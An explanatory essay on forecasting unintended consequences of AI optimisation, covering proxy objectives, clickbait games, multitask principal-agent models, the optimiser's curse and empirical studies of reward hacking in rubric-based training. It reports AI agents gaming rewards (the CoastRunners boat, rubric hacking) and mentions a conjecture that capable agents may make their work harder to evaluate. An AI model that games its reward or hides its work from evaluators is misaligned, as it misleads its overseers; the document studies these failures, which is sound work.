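# Using game theory and system modelling to anticipate unintended consequences of optimising AI

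## What does it mean to anticipate an unintended consequence?

An unintended consequence of an AI system is an effect its builders did not aim for. Many of these effects come from optimisation. A system that optimises a stated objective settles on whatever scores highest, even if that damages things the objective leaves out, and people outside the system may change their behaviour once it is running. Economists, computer scientists and engineers have developed several ways to predict these effects before deployment. Some belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The rest belong broadly to system modelling, which describes the parts of a system and how they influence one another.

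### A recommender that maximises clicks

A video site might use software to pick which videos to suggest to each visitor. The company would like visitors to see videos they are glad to have watched. Its server logs don't record whether visitors are glad, but they do record clicks, so the engineers set the software to maximise clicks.

An *objective* is a rule that ranks outcomes from worse to better. The video site has an intended objective, satisfied viewers, and a stated one, clicks. Clicks are a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the system maximises as a stand-in for what its designers want. The *optimiser* is the procedure that searches for high scores. It produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The site's policy chooses a video for each visitor at each moment. Many optimisers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries actions,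 receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine-learning results, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. At the video site, a click might earn a reward of 1 and an ignored suggestion 0.

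YouTube once worked much like this. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said it had designed its discovery features to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. Business Insider recounts an example from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, in which a viewer looking for footage of a fight clicked on a promising title and found a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer kept trying other videos, and the software counted every click as a success. YouTube switched its target to watch time in March 2012. By 2019 it was looking for another measure, "quality watch time", and Fortune (2019) reported that the company had not settled how it would work.

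Clicks and viewing time are still some evidence of what people like. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued in September 2026 that engagement can fall by half when users get a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He had a stake in the question, since Australia was then consulting on whether to make platforms offer such a feed. But the claim is plausible, and it fits with engagement being a proxy that partly tracks the intended objective. Finer comparisons between posts show where the proxy falls short. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, examined their feeds, and found that the ranking amplified posts at odds with a user's values more than posts in line with them. People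 reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking counts those replies as interest.

A gap between a proxy and the true goal is dangerous because a policy can do better on the proxy while doing worse on the goal. Suppose a video recommender uses clicks as a proxy for viewer satisfaction. Policy A suggests videos with plain titles and gets 50 clicks and 40 satisfied viewers per 1,000 suggestions. Policy B suggests videos with sensational titles and gets 90 clicks but only 20 satisfied viewers. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a proxy is "hackable" if at least one such pair of policies exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) states this formally as one policy scoring strictly higher than another on the proxy reward, r̂, and strictly lower on the true reward, r\*. A proxy can meet this definition even if training never produces a policy like B.

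If training does lead there, the result is a *specification failure*: the system does well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. In the best-known case, OpenAI researchers trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as reward. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

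A *side effect* is a change that the system causes in something its objective does not mention. For example, a feed that optimises for clicks can shift political opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. A side effect can occur even when the objective is a good one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but soaks pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles. The passengers want to arrive quickly, as the car intends, but its model of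 the world does not include the effect of splashing pedestrians.

### Unintended and unforeseen

The classic treatment of unintended consequences is the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton traced the unexpected results that deliberate acts often have to five sources. These include ignorance, since nobody can know everything that affects an outcome, and error, such as repeating what worked before after circumstances have changed. People may also care so much about the immediate result that they don't consider later ones, or feel bound by a basic value to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton illustrated this last case with Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that gradually weakened the ethic itself.

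The remaining source is prediction itself, because people may respond to a public forecast in ways that make it fail. In Merton's example, Marx's prediction that workers would sink deeper into misery encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend. The same effect can make forecasts about AI hard to check. If engineers redesign their recommender after reading a warning that it will fill up with clickbait, the clickbait never appears and the warning looks mistaken.

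Merton's title has "unanticipated" where most people now use "unintended". Intention depends on what someone was aiming at and anticipation on what they knew, so a company can foresee a harm, not want it, and go ahead anyway. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The people whose feeds it filtered spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. If a platform knows this and leaves the toxic posts in place, the toxicity is unintended but hardly unanticipated. Accepting a known harm is sometimes reasonable. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if every road to the destination has puddles, the user may learn that some splashing is unavoidable and keep the car.

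They also give an example of a real surprise. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. The problem of people lying on the floor emerged only after the product reached Asia. Anticipating such a consequence means stating before deployment that it may happen, and giving reasons that others can check. Preventing it is a separate decision, which usually involves a trade-off.

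### A game between two video makers

Video makers watch what succeeds and adjust their work, but so far we have treated their videos as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to recommend. Predicting this kind of response takes some game theory.

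A *game* consists of players, the choices available to each, and *payoffs*, which are numbers measuring how well each player does under every combination of choices. For example, two video makers, Ana and Ben, each choose between an honest title and a bait title. If both titles are honest, the site attracts 100,000 visits a day, and Ana and Ben get half each. Each bait title reduces the total by 10,000 because disappointed people leave. But the site ranks by clicks, so a bait title beside an honest one gets 70,000 of the remaining 90,000 visits. The table gives payoffs in thousands of daily visits, Ana's first.

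| | Ben: honest title | Ben: bait title |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: honest title** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **Ana: bait title** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that serves them best, given what the others do. If Ben is honest, Ana gets 50 with an honest title and 70 with bait. If Ben uses bait, she gets 20 with an honest title and 40 with bait. Bait is therefore her best response either way, and by symmetry it is also Ben's. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The only one here is for both to use bait, which gets them 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both were honest. The site's daily visits also fall from 100,000 to 80,000, even though its software put the most clickable video first every time.

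Now suppose the site ignores clicks and splits visits evenly between Ana and Ben. If one uses a bait title and the other an honest one, there are 90,000 visits in total, or 45,000 each. If Ben is honest, Ana gets 50,000 visits with an honest title and 45,000 with bait. If Ben uses bait, she gets 45,000 with an honest title and 40,000 with bait. She therefore stays honest in both cases. Ana and Ben have the same tastes as before, but the equilibrium has moved to honest titles because the ranking rule changed their payoffs.

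The numbers are invented, but *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) proves something similar in a much more detailed game. Creators choose how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so at lower cost. Users refuse content that is worse than not watching at all, and the platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept. The paper shows that, for some costs and tastes, this rule can leave users worse off than random recommendations would, and can leave the platform with less engagement than ranking by quality would. However, a platform cannot easily rank by quality, because it often cannot observe quality.

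Two further results go against the simple table. In their model's equilibrium, better content tends to carry more clickbait, a pattern they also found in a set of Twitter posts. Making such tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people watch, though most people would probably guess the opposite.

### Three strengths of prediction

Anticipating an unintended consequence can mean claiming that a harm is possible, predicting which way behaviour will change, or predicting how much it will change and when. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one.

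One clear case is enough to establish that a harm is possible. The CoastRunners boat is such a case for racing games scored by points. Another comes from a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that is extremely hard to finish, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. A mathematical proof that a bad equilibrium exists also establishes possibility, within the assumptions of the model. Claims that a harm is possible are very hard to refute, because a search that finds no exploit may have been too short. They also depend on the setting. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle forever if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere.

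A claim about the direction of an effect is more useful because it can be shown to be wrong. We can test it by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group and checking whether the difference between that group and everyone else has the predicted sign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where it did not. A short-video platform wanted people to go to bed, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to rest. During the campaign week, the treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its overall use by 2.18 percent. The most likely explanation, based on the paper's evidence, is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. They responded when the campaign showed them more, and the recommender learned from this and kept supplying related videos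 after the campaign ended.

Predicting the sign of an effect correctly once is weak evidence of skill, because a coin flip would be right half the time. Ten correct predictions in a row would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries. A sign found on one platform also may not hold on another. Before the experiment on X, studies that switched off the ranking algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect.

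Claims about the size or timing of an effect are the hardest to get right and the easiest to score. Before launch, the forecaster writes down a range and a probability, for instance a 90 percent chance that late-night use will fall by between 2 and 10 percent. Over many such forecasts, about nine in ten ranges should contain the measured value, and the ranges should be narrow enough to beat a crude rule like "nothing will change". The 14.75 percent that Luo and colleagues report was measured afterwards, so it would not count as such a forecast. They followed users for two months, which matters for testing claims about timing, because an evaluation that stopped with the campaign would have missed that the extra use went on for weeks. Because predictions can defeat themselves, as Merton pointed out, a fair test requires either withholding the forecast from the people who could act on it or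 running the original design on a random group regardless.

The methods for producing forecasts differ mainly in their inputs. Principal-agent theory, the economics of getting someone else to act on your behalf, starts from incentives, including what is rewarded and what goes unmeasured. Operations research, the mathematics of choosing among plans, uses the estimated value of each plan and the likely error in that estimate. Causal diagrams require knowing which variables influence which others. Game theory uses the other players' choices and payoffs, and models of adaptation use the way people change their behaviour once a system makes decisions about them. System dynamics uses accumulations and delays, such as a loss of viewers' trust that builds over months while clicks stay steady. Forecasts of reward hacking use records of past training runs.

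## Why does rewarding what is measured damage what is not?

In principal-agent theory, an employer is a *principal* and the employee who acts for it is an *agent*. A video site and its recommender are another such pair. In the standard version of the theory, the agent has a single task, and paying for results gets more work done but makes the agent's income depend partly on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks. Paying for results then also shifts the agent's attention from one task to another.

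### Teachers and building contractors

One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Standardised tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and opponents of the scheme argued that teachers would sacrifice both.

In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The principal sees an imperfect measure of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on whatever it can measure. The agent adds effort to a task until the commission for a little more effort equals the cost of that effort.

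If a teacher finds preparing students for tests and encouraging their curiosity equally tiring, and only test scores earn a commission, every hour pays better when spent on test preparation, so curiosity gets no time. The teacher will do both only if both pay the same. Nobody can measure curiosity, so it can't earn a commission, and a school that wants both can't pay one for test scores either. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. They also assume that people don't mind working, up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed wage still puts in a reasonable day and is willing to divide it as the school asks.

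Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without care that nobody can measure, the best contract in their model has no such bonus, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. Timely-completion clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

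A principal can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. This requires tasks that can be separated, and a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Some evidence for the theory comes from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. The model predicts this pattern because employees work under weaker incentives than contractors. But Holmstrom and Milgrom already knew of the finding when they wrote, so it wasn't a forecast.

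*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the idea to AI. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it does not specify what should happen in every situation, and a reward function usually has the same gap. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task and overlook a second, not harming anyone in the break room. Even a designer who identifies every task may be able to reward only some of them. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but much harder to reward it for letting other drivers merge.

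### An AI as the agent

Wang and Huang (2026) turned this into a formal model of AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should want to deny: output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort (such as computing time) is limited. A fifth axiom, introduced later, concerns tools.

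They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. The *true weight* of a quality is how much the designer cares about it, and the *reward weight* is how much the evaluation pays for it. The agent acts on a mixture of the two, the *effective weight*:

effective weight = λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's motive that comes from the reward. The rest comes from the designer's goals, which the agent has adopted. An unmeasured quality earns no reward, so its effective weight is (1 − λ) times its true weight.

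Wang and Huang's main result is that unmeasured qualities get less effort than in the ideal allocation, the one the designer would choose with the same budget. The proof uses the ratio of effective to true weight, which is lowest for the unmeasured qualities. If one of them got at least its ideal effort, each measured quality would get more than its ideal, because its ratio is higher. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

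They call this ratio the *distortion index*. According to their rules, a measured quality gets more than its ideal effort if its index is above 1 and less if its index is below 1, and qualities with a higher index get more effort than those with a lower one. Employers can rarely calculate anything like this for their staff, but engineers can often compute how an AI system's reward model (the software that scores its outputs) responds to each quality. They can also ask experts for the true weights, and estimate λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation. If the rules held, engineers could use the index to predict before deployment which qualities will suffer and which will suffer most.

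### Trying the index on an example

Suppose an AI system writes research reports, and its designers care equally about readability, thoroughness and accuracy, so each has a true weight of 1. The evaluation's reward weights readability at 1.2 and thoroughness at 3, and does not measure accuracy. Half of the system's motive comes from the reward, so λ is 0.5. The system has 100 units of effort to spend, and e units spent on a quality produce 2√e of it.

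When a quality already receives e units of effort, one more unit adds 1/√e to that quality. At the system's optimum, the effective weight divided by √e must be the same for all three qualities, since otherwise the system could do better by moving effort from one to another. Effort is therefore proportional to the square of the effective weight. The squares are 1.21, 4 and 0.25, which sum to 5.46, so readability gets 1.21/5.46 of the budget, or about 22 units.

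| | Readability | Thoroughness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weight | 1.2 | 3 | none |
| Effective weight | 1.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Distortion index | 1.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ideal effort | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Actual effort | 22 | 73 | 5 |

The true value of the reports is 30.8, about 11 percent below the ideal of 34.6. Accuracy suffers badly, as the theorem predicts. But readability has an index of 1.1, so under the rule it should get more than its ideal effort, and it actually gets a third less than the ideal.

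The rule fails because the total effort is fixed. The evaluation over-rewards both thoroughness and readability, but it rewards thoroughness so heavily that effort shifts there from readability. The correct threshold is the ratio of two *budget multipliers*, each of which is the gain from one extra unit of effort at the optimum. The multiplier is 0.234 in the system's own allocation, using effective weights, and 0.173 in the ideal allocation, using true weights. The threshold is therefore about 1.35, and only qualities with an index above it get more than their ideal effort.

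The rule for indices below 1 can also fail. If the evaluation rewarded only readability, at 0.9, its index would be 0.95. The system would still put about 64 units into readability, nearly twice the ideal, because the alternatives yield even less.

The ranking rule holds when all true weights are equal, but not in general. For example, a system might have two qualities, accuracy with a true weight of 4 and no reward, and politeness with a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 2. With λ still at 0.5, accuracy has an index of 0.5 and politeness 1.5, yet accuracy gets 64 units of effort and politeness 36. The ideal split would be 94 for accuracy and 6 for politeness, so in this example the index correctly ranks the qualities by effort relative to the ideal.

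The result on unmeasured qualities still holds. A fixed budget does not allow every quality to gain or every quality to lose, so the threshold always lies between the lowest index and the highest. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest index, so they always get too little, while whichever quality has the highest index always gets too much. Wang and Huang's example of sycophancy, in which human raters overvalue pleasing answers relative to correct ones, also holds, because with only those two qualities the overvalued one must gain and the other must lose. For a quality in the middle, its own index is not enough to predict even the direction of the change. The forecaster also needs the weights of all the other qualities and, in general, needs to know how effort turns into quality.

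### Does coverage shrink as tools multiply?

Many AI systems now act as agents, using tools such as web search, email and code execution. Wang and Huang argue that the measurement problem gets worse as a system gains more tools. Their fifth axiom is that each tool adds at least one quality to get right, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether search results are put correctly into an email. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If each tool and each pair adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools, but about 10 percent with 100.

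The arithmetic is right, but it depends on three assumptions. First, the fraction of pairs that interact must stay the same as the team adds tools. If each new tool interacted with only about five others, the number of qualities would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and the team could keep up. Second, each check must have some minimum cost, which rules out cheap automated tests that cover many pairs at once. Third, spending on evaluation must grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang defend this third assumption by noting that connecting a new tool takes roughly the same amount of work each time, while testing it against all the existing ones takes more work each time.

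One objection is that a single judge could score the whole job, without listing the pairs. Such a score can respond to thousands of qualities, but it is hard to make it respond to each in the right proportion. One reply to the objection is that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, which leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. But the designer's own valuation is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would choose the ideal allocation. We therefore cannot tell how far off a score will be by counting its dimensions.

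Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking becomes more severe "without bound" as coverage falls. This does not follow from their model, because their main result does not show that distortion increases as coverage falls. In the research report example, dropping the reward for readability raises the loss from 11 to 18 percent, but dropping the reward for thoroughness as well, so that nothing is measured, lowers it to zero. Only the system's own motive is left, and it weighs the three qualities correctly. Similarly, the teacher on a fixed wage splits the day as the school asks because no part of it pays extra.

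The same thing happens as the number of tools grows. Suppose that every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality with a true weight of 1, and that the evaluation rewards one quality per tool with a weight of 3. With λ at 0.5 and the same square-root production as before, the system loses 20 percent of the attainable value with 10 tools, 7 percent with 100, and less than 1 percent with 1,000. The loss shrinks because the unmeasured qualities become so numerous that their combined weight in the system's own objective exceeds that of the rewards. If the system optimised only the reward, the loss would instead rise from 57 percent with 10 tools to 86 percent with 100. Whether more tools increase the loss therefore depends heavily on λ, the extent to which the system has absorbed the designer's goals, which is probably the hardest quantity in the model to measure.

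They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They give a partial argument but say they have not proved it.

### When effort on one task helps another

So far, more effort on one quality has meant less effort on the others. Economists call two tasks *substitutes* if working on one makes the other harder for the agent, and *complements* if it makes the other easier. For a teacher, grammar drills and class discussion are substitutes if the drills leave no energy for discussion, and complements if students who know their grammar are easier to hold a discussion with.

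Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best commission on test scores when nobody can measure higher-order thinking. If risk doesn't matter, the best commission is the value of basic skills plus any resulting gain in higher-order thinking, or minus any loss. Suppose a unit of either is worth 1 to the school. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from higher-order thinking, the best commission is 0.5. If it has no effect on higher-order thinking, the best commission is 1, and if it adds half a unit, the best commission is 1.5. In that last case, the school should reward test scores more strongly than if it cared only about test scores.

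Wang and Huang discuss this case only briefly. They say that effort on a measured quality can also improve a related unmeasured one, and that this reduces the distortion but does not remove it. In the example of the research reports, this spillover can do more than reduce the distortion. Suppose that looking up more sources makes a report more accurate as well as more thorough, so that each unit of effort on thoroughness also counts as a fraction of a unit on accuracy.

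| Spillover from thoroughness to accuracy | Accuracy achieved | Accuracy in the ideal allocation | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 11.5 | 11% |
| A quarter of a unit | 9.0 | 11.0 | 2% |
| Half a unit | 12.8 | 12.2 | 0.4% |

With a spillover of half a unit, the reports are more accurate than the designers would have chosen, even though nobody measures accuracy. Readability is now the only quality that suffers. A forecaster who knows only which qualities go unmeasured can therefore get the direction of the effect on them wrong. The forecaster also needs to know which qualities tend to improve together, which engineers can often learn from small training runs.

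If two tasks are substitutes, giving them to separate agents may be easier with AI systems than with people, since a second copy of a model costs little to run. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a designer who gives copies of one model different rewards and combines their outputs. It proves that this can produce results that no single reward could get from one copy, though only under certain conditions. For example, if prompts can only ask for broad topics, a single copy asked for a reference list may concentrate on one part of what the designer wants. Merging lists from two copies with different prompts can produce a more balanced one.

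### An earlier model in which the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had already examined how much harm an incomplete objective can cause. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The robot gives no weight to anything outside the proxy, which corresponds to a λ of 1.

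Their example is a recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If attributes cannot go below zero, the recommender ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. Someone who checked the results halfway would have concluded the proxy was working well.

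Here the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall very far. Whether this describes a real system depends on what the system can damage. The harm from a dull report is limited, since at worst nobody reads it, but a community's well-being can drop a long way.

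They also study two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out, which works in the model but requires the robot to know what those things are. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Wang and Huang's model doesn't include time, so it can't describe this rise and fall or predict when hacking will begin. Researchers try to forecast the onset of hacking from training records instead.

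### Evidence from training runs

The closest evidence comes from training with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge marks which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. About 90 percent of the rubric weight they analysed went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 percent to things it should avoid, such as errors.

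Three leading AI models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical questions with an accurate judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Multi-task theory predicts this pattern, although the evidence is correlational. The drop in conciseness may also have a simpler cause than neglect, since adding content makes an answer longer.

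The theory does not cover some of the hacking in these experiments. With a weaker judge, the model increasingly earned credit for criteria that it had not met. By the end of medical training, all three of the stronger models rejected 65 percent of the newly credited criteria, up from 39 percent at the start. Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation correctly measures the qualities it covers, so their index would not capture this. Their model also leaves out the optimiser's curse, in which errors in the estimates favour whichever option ranks highest.

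Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, come closer to testing the effect of the weights by experiment. They trained a model on chat questions and found that the total rubric score kept rising while scores for conciseness, which the rubric measured but gave little weight, fell steadily. They then changed the training so that answers were compared separately on each broad quality, and every quality counted equally. The average score late in training rose from 67.4 to 72.5 on a chat benchmark and from 40.7 to 49.7 on a set of hard science questions. On medical questions, where the original weights were already more even, it rose only from 53.8 to 55.7. Uneven weights therefore seem to cause part of the damage.

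Even the lopsided rubric left the model better than before training, when it scored 61.8 on the chat benchmark. Wang and Huang's model does not allow for this improvement because it fixes the total amount of effort, so a reward can only redirect it. Under that assumption, the designers would do best to reward nothing. Real training also makes a system more capable, and that gain can exceed the loss from misdirected effort.

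There is less evidence on tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that AI agents exploited flaws more often when tasks required longer chains of tool use. This is consistent with the idea that complexity grows faster than evaluation, but a long chain can reuse the same two tools, so the finding does not isolate the effect of having more tools. Wang and Huang propose testing this more directly by giving one model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation does not measure.

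None of these experiments tested the distortion index. That would mean eliciting true weights, estimating λ and writing down a prediction before training, which Wang and Huang leave to future work. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index, but this version measures how well a set of test questions covers each quality and does not compare reward weights with true ones. Nadaf also proposes an experiment to validate it, which had not been run when the library was released. Researchers would build a reward model that deliberately omits one quality, compute the index, train a language model against the reward model, and check whether the quality with the worst index is the one that deteriorates.

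That would be a useful start, but a fairly easy test, because the researchers would know which quality they had removed. A more informative test would be to take an ordinary reward model with, say, five qualities and predict whether each will rise or fall. The qualities in the middle matter most, because the published rule and the corrected threshold give different predictions for them.

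## Why does the best-looking plan disappoint?

In the multi-task model, an evaluation is accurate about whatever it covers. Real estimates contain errors, and an optimiser that compares many options tends to pick one whose error makes it look better than it is. Operations researchers have studied how large this effect is, how to correct for it, and what happens when a plan leaves out a cost.

### The optimiser's curse

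Suppose a delivery company compares 100 route plans, and its analysts estimate each plan's true value with some error. Values are measured on a scale where the average plan is worth 0. The true values and the errors both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve on which about two-thirds of values lie between −1 and 1. The estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Even so, the plan with the highest estimate looks worth about 3.5 on average but is worth only about 1.8.

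Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error. Both have a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because true values and errors vary equally, on average half of that 3.5 is true value and half is error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation. With true values spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the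 0.22 first reported, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate is still reasonable. In the delivery example, it is the best available choice and beats a random plan by 1.8. But it would be a mistake to believe the estimate of 3.5 and, say, pay 3 for the plan.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before using it:

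corrected estimate = average + s × (estimate − average)

Here s is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example s is 1/2, so the company should expect 1.8 from a plan that looks worth 3.5, and on average it will get that.

Shrinking can also change which plan ranks first, if some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose plan A looks worth 3 with an error variance of 4, and plan B looks worth 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Then s is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the corrected values are 0.6 and 1.2, so B is the better choice even though its original estimate was half of A's.

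Finding s is hard because the spread of the 100 estimates shows the total variance but not how much of it is error. If error made up three-quarters of the total, the same winner would still look worth 3.5 but would be worth only 0.9. To tell these cases apart, the company needs repeated estimates of the same plans or a record of how past plans turned out.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution they are uncommon but not negligible, as when an analyst occasionally types a figure in pence instead of pounds. An extreme case is the Cauchy distribution. Half of its values lie between −1 and 1, so most errors are modest, but its tails thin out so slowly that it has no average. The table compares normal and Cauchy errors, with standard normal true values in both cases. For Cauchy errors it gives the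 median of the winning estimate.

| Number of plans | Normal errors: winner looks worth | Normal errors: winner is worth | Cauchy errors: winner looks worth | Cauchy errors: winner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 460 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4,600 | 0.0006 |

With normal errors, a very high estimate usually comes from a good plan and a lucky error together, so a wider search finds better plans. With Cauchy errors, a huge estimate is by far most likely to come from one huge error, and the plan behind it is probably ordinary, so a wider search finds bigger errors.

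The right correction now depends on how good the plan looks, rather than being a fixed fraction. A plan that looks worth 2 has an expected true value of about 0.7, while a plan that looks worth 46 has one of about 0.04. A company that knew how its errors were distributed would choose a plan that looked moderately good over one that looked spectacular.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this for AI training. Many language models learn from a reward model trained on human judgements, and developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail, because a model can raise its average score enormously by very rarely giving a response that is vastly overrated, which adds little to the penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of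 true quality, optimising harder keeps improving true quality.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. That is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

### Costs the plan leaves out

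A missing cost is also an error, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose the delivery company has 100 parcels to take across town, and driving past a school saves 5 pence a parcel compared with the main road. Every parcel saves the same amount, so the company's best plan is to send all 100 past the school, saving £5. This is a small *linear programme*, a problem in which the objective and the limits are all straight lines. Such problems have a best plan at a corner of the permitted range, which here means sending either every parcel past the school or none.

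Now suppose each parcel sent past the school causes 10 pence of noise and danger for the families there. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an *externality*. The plan saves the company £5 and does £10 of harm. If the company adds the 10 pence to its own costs, it loses 5 pence on each parcel it sends past the school, so it moves all 100 to the main road. Any charge above 5 pence per parcel would move them all, but a charge below 5 pence would move none.

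The company could instead limit the school street to 40 parcels, losing 5 pence on each of the other 60, or £3 in total. Whether a cap is better than a charge depends on how the harm builds up. If every parcel does 10 pence of harm, even 40 is too many. But perhaps a few vans bother nobody and the harm grows with traffic, so that the eighth parcel does 1 penny of harm, the sixteenth 2 pence and the fortieth 5 pence. Then 40 is the right limit. Sending 40 parcels saves £2 and does about £1 of harm, while sending all 100 would save £5 and do about £6.30.

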